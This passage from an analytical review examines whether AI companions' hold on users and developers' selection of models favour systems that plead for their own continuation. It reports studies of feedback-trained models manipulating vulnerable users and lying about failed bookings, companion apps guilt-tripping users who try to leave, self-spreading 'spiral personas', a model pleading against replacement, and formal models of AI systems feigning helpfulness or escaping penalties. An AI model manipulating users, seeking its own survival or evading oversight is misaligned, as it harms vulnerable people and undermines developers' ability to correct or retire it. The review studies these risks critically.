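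Another of the trial's results counts against the argument. Talking about emotional matters instead of policy raised interest in future companionship by 7.5 points, more than the warm settings did. If bonds depend largely on what people choose to talk about, they will form with almost any competent model, and selection will have smaller differences in attachment to act on.

### Drifting into reliance

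*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most people who get emotional support from AI never set out to find it. Someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague it is addressed to, and gets a sympathetic reply. That makes the chatbot an obvious place to turn the next time something goes wrong.

Their main evidence is a 28-day study conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to GPT-4o for five minutes a day. At the start and end, the researchers asked participants whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those told to talk about personal topics, the preference for a human fell by 10.3 per cent and the preference for AI rose by 11.6 per cent. Among those who could talk about anything, the preference for a human fell by 5.4 per cent and the preference for AI rose by 9.5 per cent.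 Preferences hardly changed in a group that kept to impersonal topics.

The group that could choose any topic matters most here, because nobody steered its members towards their private lives or told the model to act as a companion. On this evidence, even the planning assistant could gain devoted users if the clerks who work with it began to confide in it. But these are stated preferences, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, and people may not act on them. All the participants also used the same model, so the study can't show whether a warmer one would have had a stronger effect.

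### How many people are attached

Estimates of how common emotional reliance is differ by a factor of more than 200, mainly because researchers count different things. The newest comes from a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which Gault (2026) describes in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of American adults. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* gives OpenAI's own estimate from October 2025.

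| Source | People | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gault | Aged 15 to 22, in 16 countries | Have used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Kirk and colleagues | British adults | Used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| Kirk and colleagues | British adults | Do so every day | 4% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | American adults online | Used AI for personal or social purposes in the past six months | 27% |
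| Imagining the Digital Future Center | American adults online | Do so and would miss it "a lot" | about 6.5% |
| Platformer | ChatGPT users in a given week | Show signs of "potentially heightened" emotional attachment | 0.15% |

The high figures are weak evidence of attachment. The American survey counted anyone who had used AI to amuse themselves. This was the most common of its seven purposes, reported by 66 per cent of the group. Only 20 per cent had turned to AI when lonely. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24 per cent of the group would miss it a lot, 40 per cent a bit and 36 per cent not at all. (The 6.5 per cent in the table is 24 per cent of 27 per cent.) Almost half regularly used more than one chatbot, and one respondent expected to drop their current one for something better "with zero emotional response".

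People can also mistake practical dependence for emotional dependence. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, even the participants classed as dependent on AI gave a median answer of 1 out of 5 when asked whether they were emotionally dependent on it, and 2.5 when asked whether they always needed chatbots to be available.

In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others, but the researchers could not tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

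The strongly attached therefore seem to be a small minority, perhaps a few per cent of adults, which is roughly the range assumed in the invented example of the two models. With so few of them, the loop depends less on their subscriptions than on whether they recruit others or make themselves heard. There are certainly enough of them to make themselves heard. Dataconomy (2025) reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published its estimate, so even 0.15 per cent was about 1.2 million people.

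### Whether attachment changes what comes next

A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that selection is happening. If a developer ignores users' attachment to a chatbot when building the next one, that attachment may cause much unhappiness, but it doesn't affect how AI develops.

The best-supported way for user attachment to shape later models is through training data. Kirk and colleagues suggest that current models may be so sociable because developers tune them on ratings of single conversations. They also gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 scored the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10, and the scores rose by 0.95 points a year.

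The trait has become more common in the models that companies release, but the cause is uncertain. Developers may have decided that a friendlier tone suits a mass-market product. People who rate a single conversation have not had time to become attached to the model, so their ratings select for a good first impression, and attachment comes later as a side effect. Warmth may also become more common because it accompanies other traits that raters reward. As the researchers turned the vector up from −1.5 to +1.5, the model's score on a test of sycophancy rose from 36.9 to 88.6 per cent. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of sycophancy. The argument still needs evidence that attached users' ratings or conversations were used to train a later model and made it warmer.

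Product targets could have the same effect without anyone at the company thinking about attachment. Shi and colleagues argue that firms have strong incentives to optimise time spent, messages sent and return visits, and a model that people are attached to will tend to do well on all of these. Some users suspect as much. In the American survey, 27 per cent of those who used AI for personal or social purposes said their chatbot at times wanted to keep them talking. But having an incentive doesn't show that firms have acted on it, and for a company that charges a flat monthly fee, a customer who chats all night is also an expense. Better evidence would be an internal record showing that a developer chose one candidate model over another because users came back to it more often.

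The case for imitation by rivals rests mostly on assertion. Hendrycks and colleagues state that developers build their next models on their most successful ones and that rival companies imitate them, but they do not measure how often warmth is what gets copied. Hendrycks gives an example from another industry, the apps that copied TikTok's short videos. The rise in warmth across 100 models from many companies fits this account, but it would look much the same if the companies had arrived at warmth separately through similar training methods. Timing could help distinguish copying from separate development, since if companies copy each other, rivals' models should become warmer after one company's warm model proves popular.

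Some evidence points the other way. Members of the community in *My Boyfriend is AI* consistently said newer models had lost personality, and participants in *Large Language Lovers* felt that the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 had almost "silenced" their companions. If they were right, OpenAI released a successor without the trait these users loved most, despite their attachment.

Users can also do the copying. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in February 2026, some users who had campaigned to keep GPT-4o began building their own versions when they were about to lose it again. Attachment clearly led to copying in this case, though the link is uncertain elsewhere. A home-made companion has no marketing budget, however, and its lineage may end with the person who built it unless other people adopt it or its conversations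 end up in training data.

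## The case that the two routes strengthen each other

Suppose the county's telephone assistant starts ending its calls by telling residents how much it will miss them. Nobody wrote that line, but the supplier trains each new version on the calls residents rate most highly, and residents liked the calls that ended this way. By the time the council announces the assistant's end date, its goodbyes are already close to a plea, and the people hearing them are the ones most likely to act on it.

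People who hold the third position think cases like this make it a mistake to rank the two routes. Selection can produce a system that behaves as if it were soliciting support, and attachment makes users receptive to any system that solicits it. Either route can work alone, but on this view they do more damage together. Support for the claim about selection comes from research on AI training, and support for the claim about attachment comes mainly from psychology.

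### Training on users' approval

Companies can train a chatbot on its users' reactions, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, which cost almost nothing to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how this might change a model. They started with a small version of Llama 3 that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models, which rated its replies. The researchers retrained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the new version.

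In one set of conversations, the model acted as a therapist, and users told it they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Some users, whom the researchers call "gameable", gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users while advising everyone else properly.

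Suppose that 98 of 100 users prefer sound advice and two prefer encouragement. A model that treats everyone the same pleases at most 98 of them, while a model that can tell the two groups apart pleases all 100. Training therefore favours the second model, although nobody asked it to look for vulnerable people. The users' background descriptions hinted that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which could help the model identify them. But the result also held without these hints.

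The trained model partly meets the test for "choosing" that separates solicitation from blind selection, because its reply depended on how the user was likely to react. When Williams and colleagues gave it two users who were nearly identical except in character, it encouraged only the gullible one. They also let a trained model reason in private before replying. It almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, even when it was planning to deceive them, so a developer searching that reasoning for a selfish motive would usually have found stated concern for the user instead.

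The attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. In another set of conversations, the model learned to tell users that their ticket had been booked when the booking tool had failed. When the researchers had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead. Adding standard safety examples improved the model's scores on published safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice in the therapy conversations. Similarly, a developer who filtered out open pleas for survival might end up with a model that got the same result more subtly.

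However, the experiment's biggest weakness is that none of the users were real. The researchers also rewarded the model for winning approval in the next reply or two, not for its own survival, and the experiment doesn't show that it would have tried a new approach if an old one had failed. When they tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. A model could learn to recruit campaigners this way only if its training rewarded it for what users did weeks later.

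In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that selection could produce systems that deliberately seek influence, as well as systems that only appear to. Training searches through a huge number of possible ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Once some candidates understand the world well enough, one that seeks influence will also score well, because scoring well gets it deployed. The score therefore can't distinguish a system that aims to help from one that helps in order to gain influence. Christiano also pointed out that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, whereas only a narrow range would match what its developers intended. But he didn't know how often training would come across influence-seeking systems.

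Christiano's argument about training in general extends easily to affection. If a company keeps the models that users love, a system that wants influence has a reason to be lovable. Williams and colleagues showed that selection can produce manipulative behaviour, but there is much less evidence that it also produces a lasting desire for influence.

### An audience that cares

A plea only works on someone who cares what happens to whoever is pleading, so the caregiving system matters here as well as the attachment system. An AI companion can turn to each of its users for help, as De Freitas points out in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, whereas a celebrity doesn't turn to each devoted fan. De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially susceptible because they have fewer others to look after, and the telephone assistant calls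 people of this kind.

This suggests that if researchers made people more attached to an AI companion, for instance through repeated conversations or by having it confide in them, its displays of distress should be more effective at keeping them in the conversation. De Freitas leaves this prediction for others to test. If the prediction is right, any increase in attachment makes later appeals more effective.

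De Freitas's main evidence that companions already make such appeals is an audit of how six popular companion apps respond when users say goodbye (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*). GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app. Five of the apps used emotional pressure, in 37.4 per cent of replies on average, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. For example, companions complained that the user was leaving too soon or claimed that they would suffer alone. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never did.

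The researchers then tried the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In another, 1,137 people read such an exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Four of the six replies show the pattern:

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent, on average | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
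|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Plea not to leave, because it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 70 |
| Description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |

These results count against the idea that pleading is powerful. The plea kept people talking a little longer than a neutral farewell did, but much less than curiosity did, and it put people off the app. Guilt didn't explain any of the extra messages, and one participant replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

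But these participants had only just met the companion, and De Freitas's prediction is about people who have grown attached to one. De Freitas and colleagues found no difference between 5 and 15 minutes of earlier conversation, but they tested only the hint about one more thing to say, and ten extra minutes is too little time to form a relationship. AI appeals for petitions worked best on people who already supported the cause, which gives some reason to expect attached users to react differently.

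The audit also can't show whether a company deliberately wrote the lines that put emotional pressure on users, training produced them, or a character's creator asked for a clingy personality. Most of the apps earn money from advertisements or paid extras, so their owners have a motive to keep people talking. But a companion that begs users to stay for ten more minutes is very different from one that asks them to lobby a council.

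### Spiral personas

The best-known case in which the two routes seem to mix is the "spiral personas" that Lopez described in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. They got the name because many of them were obsessed with spirals. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, nearly all involving GPT-4o. A typical user claimed to have "awakened" an AI, introduced it on Reddit, and posted its long statement about its own consciousness. Soon the AI was writing most of the account's posts, and the user's earlier interests disappeared from them. Users called the pair of human and AI a "dyad".

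Many dyads then started projects on the persona's behalf. Some campaigned for AI rights, and others set up forums and websites to spread the personas' quasi-religious ideas. Users also shared two kinds of text meant to recreate personas. A "seed" is a short prompt designed to bring out this general type of persona in anybody's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. A "spore" is a fuller record of one particular persona, which lets its user revive it in a new conversation or on another company's model. The AI often suggested the move to another model.

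Both routes could be operating here. Selection favours personas whose users post seeds, just as it favours Nova over Stella. The personas also asked for help and got it. Bonds often turned romantic after the awakening but, to Lopez's surprise, an earlier habit of romantic role-play didn't predict who got involved. In these cases, the persona's claims about itself may have created the attachment that later made its requests effective.

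Lopez also noted that future models will have information about the success of the campaign to bring back GPT-4o, since accounts of it can enter their training data. A later system could then deliberately solicit the kind of campaign that attached users ran in 2025.

The evidence is weak, however. Lopez collected the cases by hand from public posts and found only a few transcripts. The collection leaves out people who had such a persona but never posted about it, so it can't show how common the personas were or that they made people post.

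In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed the conversations themselves, using 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about four times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than 50 per cent longer after a claim of sentience than after other messages. Some users developed rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next, much like Lopez's spores, and many feared that a company would erase it.

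The pattern in the chat logs would appear if attachment and appeals strengthened each other, but also if long, intimate conversations contained more of everything. Moore and colleagues found their participants largely through a support group and publicity about chatbot delusions, so we can infer little about ordinary users from the sample. About four fifths of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

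### What gets copied

Douglas points out in *Persona Parasitology* that the underlying pattern replicates, rather than the persona. If De Freitas is also right about caregiving, patterns that produce distressed personas will spread further than others, whether or not anything is suffering.

Biologists have found that a parasite's harmfulness depends partly on how it spreads, and Douglas applies this to AI. A pattern that depends on a long private relationship should become fairly mild, because the user has to stay well enough to keep coming back. A pattern that spreads through Reddit can do more harm, since the user only has to stay well enough to post. A pattern that spreads through training data could be the most harmful, because it no longer needs the user once the text is online.

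Douglas therefore predicted that distinct types, each suited to one way of spreading, would appear within about a year. Features that help any pattern survive, such as a wish to continue and talk of AI rights, should persist, while spirals and alchemical symbols should come and go. If companies tried to suppress the personas, subtler ones should emerge within months. More tentatively, Douglas expected cases to divide into very mild and very harmful ones, with fewer in between.

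Douglas also said it would count against the theory if personas still all looked alike in late 2026, or if single personas spread in several ways at once. It is now late 2026, but judging the first prediction would take a systematic count of personas and how they spread, which Lopez's collection can't provide.

Experiments on AI agents offer an indirect test. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on to other agents. In one set-up, each agent talked to the next and then lost its memory of the conversation, keeping only its files. Over many generations, the researchers selected the messages that spread best along this chain and had a language model rewrite them. One message began by asking agents to record their views on AI rights. Several agents later, only a promise to treat the next mind as real remained. Messages that changed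 in this way kept spreading just as well, which fits Douglas's distinction between a pattern's success and what its carriers say.

Another of their results casts doubt on how much selection shaped the spiral personas. The messages they bred were full of language about consciousness and resonance, like that of Lopez's personas. But when the researchers had a language model write new messages from scratch, without selection, 96 per cent mentioned consciousness or persistence, compared with 99 per cent of the bred ones. Language about resonance was slightly more common in the new messages. These themes seem to come mostly from what language models associate with spreading ideas, although removing them made harmful messages less successful on average. Spiral personas may have resembled one another for the same reason.

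In these experiments, a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune to such patterns. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to start a self-spreading message on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but no sign of great success. Human users can't be protected by the same method because they don't run on written instructions that someone else can edit.

### Users who mean to help

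A commenter on Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected to the idea of parasitism. Users who believe that a sentient being is in trouble may see themselves as giving it humanitarian aid. They may be wrong about the facts, but their behaviour needs no exotic explanation. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a strange kind of text that infects people and makes them put up large buildings, without mentioning that Christians believe the text is true.

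Lopez replied that many users also enjoyed the sense of importance the AI gave them, and that good motives don't rule out parasitism. An ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might feel happy and want to share the feeling, but the fungus would still be a parasite.

Both could be right, because altruism may be the means by which these patterns spread. A developer trying to retire a model faces much the same problem whether the protesters are kind or deluded. But the objection matters for choosing a remedy, because better evidence about sentience might change what people do if they act mainly on a belief that the AI is sentient, but might not if they act mainly out of attachment. And if some AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, part of the altruism won't have been misguided.

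### How the routes might come apart

An experiment could test whether attachment makes appeals stronger. Researchers would randomly assign people to either a warm or a cold model for several weeks, then have the model ask half of each group to write to the council. Suppose that without the request, 2 per cent of the less attached group and 10 per cent of the more attached group write. If the request adds 2 percentage points in both groups, the effects of the two routes add up, and it makes sense to measure them separately. If it adds 2 points in the less attached group and 15 in the more attached group, ranking the routes would miss most of the effect.

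A second experiment could test whether selection by users produces solicitation. Researchers would train two copies of a model, only one on users' ratings, and then tell both that a successor was about to replace them. If both pleaded equally often, the pleading would have to come from somewhere else, such as stories about AI in the training data. Claude Opus 4 sent its pleas in a fictional office where nobody was attached to it, which suggests that solicitation can start without users' attachment.

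Developers may also be able to remove appeals without giving up companionship. Flourish, which offers emotional support, put no pressure on departing users in the audit. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots' responses to delusional users, research assistants noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and told a user to "stay with me", while GPT-5 avoided claiming consciousness and calmed the user down. Neither audit measured how attached people became. If people bond just as strongly with a model that never pleads, and fight just as hard to keep it, then training a model not to plead would address solicitation but not selection by attachment.

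## The case that human control of training and deployment outweighs both

People who hold this position think human choices about which AI systems to build, sell and switch off matter more than anything the systems say to users or anything users feel about them. They compare AI development to dog breeding. A developer can train a chatbot to stop pleading with users, much as a breeder can stop breeding from dogs whose puppies bite. AI systems don't reproduce, so people decide which ones are made and kept in use.

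### The comparison with dog breeding

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2024) accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. But they object to Hendrycks's argument because dog breeding meets them too: puppies vary, they take after their parents, and some leave more descendants than others. The outcome depends on who does the selecting and what they want. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or keep them from mating, so many breeds have become meek and obedient.

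Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems, by contrast, are still firmly under human control. OpenAI's engineers built GPT-5 as the successor to GPT-4, and the company decided to release it. GPT-4 did not compete in the wild and leave slightly different copies of itself, one of which became GPT-5.

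Hendrycks expects competition between companies to override what the breeders want. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines also compete, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements helped bankrupt the company. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI can go wrong in many more ways than an aeroplane and that engineers understand it less well. But breeders improved crops and animals long before anyone knew about genes.

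An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness until it was safe to show it. Boudry and Friederich answer that this argument assumes the system is already selfish, so it can't explain how selection made the system selfish. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it is less reassuring about strategic solicitation, which could start in some other way. Christiano's influence-seeking systems, for example, come from training that rewards good performance, without a long history of competition between AI systems. Boudry and Friederich explicitly do not rule out other disasters involving deceptive AI.

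Boudry's later essay on the evidence of deception, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), argues that language models continue stories. If testers put a model in a story about a rogue AI, it will write what a rogue AI would write, just as it will declare its love in a romance. When a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it and selects against the behaviour in later releases, which Boudry calls "domestication working as advertised". The pleas that Claude Opus 4 sent in a fictional office fit this account quite well. But a councillor who receives such a plea has to deal with it even if the system that wrote it was continuing a story.

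### Selected to please

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking where the drive to survive comes from. A living thing dies unless it keeps taking in food and repairing itself. Natural selection has removed the organisms that were bad at this, and the survivors have an inbuilt drive to keep going. An AI system has no such history, and its goals come from its users. If the power fails, it stops until the data centre's staff restart it.

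People keep technologies that are useful to them, and Heylighen thinks the same pressure shapes AI. Developers speed up this process by training models on people's ratings. The result should be a system that is "submissive, or sycophantic" rather than one driven to dominate.

If this is right, the planning assistant has no reason of its own to seek renewal of its contract. It could still write to the council as a step towards a goal that someone gave it, such as clearing the backlog of applications. Heylighen argues that language models won't take monstrous steps towards an ordinary goal, because they choose steps that seem plausible given the human writing they learned from, and that a model asked to make paperclips will therefore never suggest using human flesh. But a human official would ask a councillor for more time, so this tendency wouldn't stop the planning assistant from sending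 its letters. Heylighen also accepts that a model trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and relies on further training to prevent it.

### Whether docility answers the worry

Heylighen concedes that a system selected to please creates a different danger, because it may reinforce people's unhealthy beliefs. Heylighen also mentions ELIZA, a 1960s program that some users became attached to even though it did little more than turn their statements into questions. Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, lists "obsequiousness" among the traits that designers select for. Neither author considers how selecting systems that please users might affect efforts to withdraw them.

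A docile system may be the hardest kind to withdraw. Few people would object to the county switching off the planning assistant if it pestered councillors. But residents rang the council in tears to keep the telephone assistant, which has never disobeyed anyone.

"Control" can mean two things. For Boudry and Friederich, people have control if they decide which systems reproduce. But people can have that power and still be unable to change or retire a system when they have good reason to. Breeders have complete control over bulldogs, yet many bulldogs struggle to breathe because buyers like flat faces. Every buyer chose freely, and a kennel that bred healthier dogs with longer noses might lose customers.

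The comparison with airlines also fails here. Passengers and regulators both want planes that don't crash, so airlines face both market and legal pressure to be safe. But users who love a flattering chatbot want the trait that a regulator might want to remove.

Boudry has discussed something close to this with three critics, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*. The critics distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They think AI is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. In passages that Boudry quotes, they point out that a firm may select for docility while the platforms that use its models select for engagement. They also ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis to be a stronger drug.

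Boudry replies that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners shaped the old breeds without any central plan. A chatbot made to be addictive is like a cigarette, because the harm comes from a company's wish for profit. Saying that the chatbot manipulates people adds nothing, just as it adds nothing to say that a cocker spaniel's genes trick people into breeding it by giving it floppy ears.

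This is a good answer to the question of whether the chatbot is selfish, but tobacco is an awkward example for anyone who thinks human control is enough. Cigarettes have no desires and people controlled every stage of their production, yet governments have spent decades trying to get people to stop smoking.

In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that a language model in use has no stake in deceiving people, because its future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives them. User attachment weakens this argument. If users' fondness affects which models a developer keeps or brings back, as it did with GPT-4o in 2025, then replies that make people fond of a model affect its future, even if the model doesn't know this.

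Müller and colleagues also object that farmers never bred cattle for intelligence, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the ability that lets people stay in charge. Boudry answers that chess computers have surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. However, chess computers don't hold regular conversations with their users, so the comparison leaves out both solicitation and user attachment.

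Both sides, including Boudry and Friederich, accept that AI systems copying themselves without supervision could evolve to be dangerous, much as animals that escape human control and breed on their own become feral. Boudry thinks some will probably do so eventually and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. A beloved companion run from downloaded weights isn't feral, because the person running it is its breeder, but no developer has any say in what happens to it.

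### When selection favours helping people

Lo and Zhao offer a formal reply to the idea that AI will stay helpful because it depends on people. They find that this dependence often wouldn't lead selection to favour systems that benefit people.

In this model, AI systems consist of instances that each use a fixed amount of computing power. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting about three months to a year. In each generation, an instance is either self-directed or aligned. A self-directed instance uses everything it earns to finance more instances, while an aligned one spends a fraction c of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health work, and finances fewer.

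Self-directed instances multiply faster than aligned ones in an ordinary generation. Aligned instances make people healthier and richer, but that alone can't offset the difference, because those people can support every lineage, including those that did nothing for them. Aligned behaviour survives only if people give extra support to the systems that practise it.

Instances of one lineage rely on the same weights, data and infrastructure, so a fault, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown can stop them all at once. People then have an opportunity to choose which instances to restore. In Lo and Zhao's model, such a stoppage happens with probability p in each generation, and people restore each aligned instance with probability s and each self-directed instance with probability 1 − s. The number s is therefore people's accuracy, where 1 means they never make a mistake and 0.5 means they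 choose at random.

Growth compounds from one generation to the next, so a single wipe-out erases all earlier growth. If people choose perfectly and the AI can't restore itself, an entirely self-directed lineage disappears at the first failure. An entirely aligned lineage survives but may grow too slowly between failures. Under these conditions, the lineage that does best in the long run is a mix, with an aligned share of p/c, up to a maximum of 1, where p is the chance of a failure in each generation and c is the fraction of its earnings that an instance loses by helping. If failures come once in 50 generations and helping takes a tenth of an instance's earnings, the aligned share is 0.02/0.10, or 20 per cent.

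Mistakes reduce this share, because self-directed instances then get rescued without having paid for it. If people offer only restoration, and the AI can't restore itself, selection favours some aligned behaviour only when

p(2s − 1)/(1 − s) > (1 − p)c

The left side is the chance of a failure multiplied by the advantage that aligned instances have in being restored, relative to what self-directed ones get anyway. The right side is the chance of an ordinary generation multiplied by the cost of helping. With the same numbers as before, Lo and Zhao's formula gives these results:

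| People's accuracy | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 95% | 15% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 85% or less | 0% |

People must be right at least about 86 per cent of the time for selection to favour any helpful behaviour. Being right 80 per cent of the time would be much better than chance, but it would not be enough.

AI systems that can repair themselves make things worse. In the same example, once a lineage's capacity to restore itself reaches about a fifth of what people can offer, even perfect accuracy isn't enough.

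Regular rewards work much better than rescues. Suppose people also reward the systems they judge helpful in ordinary generations, by B, a fraction of an instance's normal earnings. If (2s − 1)B is at least c, selection favours a lineage in which every instance is aligned. With a reward (B) of 20 per cent and a cost (c) of 10 per cent, an accuracy (s) of 75 per cent is enough. This result supports the sceptics, because customers and governments pay for AI systems regularly, not only when the systems break down.

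### Who takes the trouble to check

It takes effort to measure accurately whether the telephone assistant makes residents healthier or only more willing to answer the phone. The county could pay someone to study this for several months, but if the supplier improved the assistant as a result, the neighbouring county would benefit without paying.

Lo and Zhao build this into the model by dividing people into those who check carefully, at some disadvantage to themselves, and those who reward AI systems at random. If the benefits of aligned AI reach everyone equally, the careful people always do worse and eventually die out. Average accuracy falls with them, and once it drops below the minimum, selection no longer favours aligned behaviour. If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only where enough people already do it. When only a few people check,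 selection doesn't favour helpful AI, so they get no benefit from checking.

In the model, carefulness is a heritable trait that spreads or disappears over generations, which poorly describes how people choose a chatbot. But the problem doesn't depend on heredity, because companies and councils can also leave the checking to others. A government could fix this by paying for the tests out of taxes, as many governments do for medicines and aircraft.

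### Penalties and what happens when they end

People can also punish systems that don't help, by refusing to deploy them or cutting off their computing power. Lo and Zhao compare four kinds of AI under such a penalty. Self-directed systems don't change their behaviour, and compliant systems help. "Display" systems stay self-directed but make themselves look helpful, and "escape" systems copy themselves to places where nobody can enforce the penalty. In their example, helping reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, looking helpful by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge one system in ten. The table shows how fast each kind grows, where 1 is the growth of an unpenalised self-directed system.

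| Share of growth that the penalty removes | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

In this example, self-direction is the best choice under a light penalty, and real compliance is best only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Under the harshest penalty, display is best, because evaluators sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake and the punishment is now severe. A regulator with unreliable tests could therefore do harm by being too strict. Better testing would reduce this risk, since the upper limit rises as evaluators make fewer mistakes.

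Lo and Zhao then ask what happens if people lose the power to decide which systems multiply. Suppose helping people reduces a system's rate of multiplication by 5 per cent, people reward systems at random and there are 50 AI generations in one human generation. The ratio of aligned to self-directed systems then falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value, because 0.95⁵⁰ is about 0.08. In other simulations, people kept rewarding helpful systems accurately enough to sustain some of them, and the decline was much slower. The aligned share averaged at least 87 per cent over the first human generation while falling towards a level between 20 and 48 per cent, so people watching such a population could reasonably think for decades that nothing was wrong.

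Boudry and Friederich could accept all of this, because in their view the decline begins only when AI systems go feral, meaning that they multiply without human permission. But Lo and Zhao suggest how people might lose that power without giving it up on purpose. Enforcing a penalty requires people who can manage without AI. A county that keeps enough planners to process applications by hand has to pay them every year but needs them only when the system fails. The more reliable the system becomes, the harder it is to justify the salaries, and the less able the county is to threaten to remove it.

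### What attachment does to accuracy

Lo and Zhao don't discuss attachment, so what follows extends their model to it. When a developer retires an AI model, all its instances stop at once, much as in the coordinated shutdown that Lo and Zhao mention. Users who campaign for its return are asking for a restoration. Lo and Zhao's model requires people to ask for the return of systems that benefited them, but attached users ask for the ones they miss.

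Suppose careful evaluators are right about what to restore 95 per cent of the time, but attached users make some of the decisions. If users' fondness is unrelated to benefit, they are right half the time. With failures once in 50 generations and a 10 per cent cost of helping, overall accuracy then falls below the minimum when attached users make about 21 per cent of the decisions. If people tend to grow fond of flatterers and attached users are right only 30 per cent of the time, that threshold drops to 15 per cent. If fondness is a decent guide to benefit and they are right 80 per cent of the time, it rises to 63 per cent.

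The damage depends mainly on whether people become attached to systems that do them good. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some reason for concern, since warm models made people want AI companionship more without measurably benefiting them. However, the trial can't be used to estimate s.

The results on penalties can be applied in the same way. In Lo and Zhao's example, a moderate penalty works because looking helpful is harder than being helpful. But a warm manner may well be easier to produce than a real improvement in someone's life. If evaluators mistake warmth for improvement, display (looking helpful) always grows faster than compliance (being helpful), and no penalty can change that. Users' ratings would be a particularly bad test, because warmth affects them directly.

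All these figures depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They have no record of past failures from which to estimate p, for instance. They tried 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration, assuming that people offer only restoration and that AI systems cannot restore themselves. In 2.4 per cent of the combinations, selection favoured enough aligned behaviour to keep the human population from shrinking as AI spread. With more favourable ranges for failures, costs, accuracy and the amount of help people need, the figure was 99.7 per cent. The model also leaves out the companies that decide which systems to build, and those companies are central to the sceptics' case.

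Adding developers to the model could help the sceptics. The model's outcome depends on the accuracy of whoever makes the decision, and a developer that tests its AI systems properly can restore the useful ones however loudly people ask for the others. Attachment lowers accuracy only if the developer gives in. Whether it can afford to refuse depends on how many of its paying customers are attached and whether a rival is ready to sell them something similar.

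## How fast each route adapts

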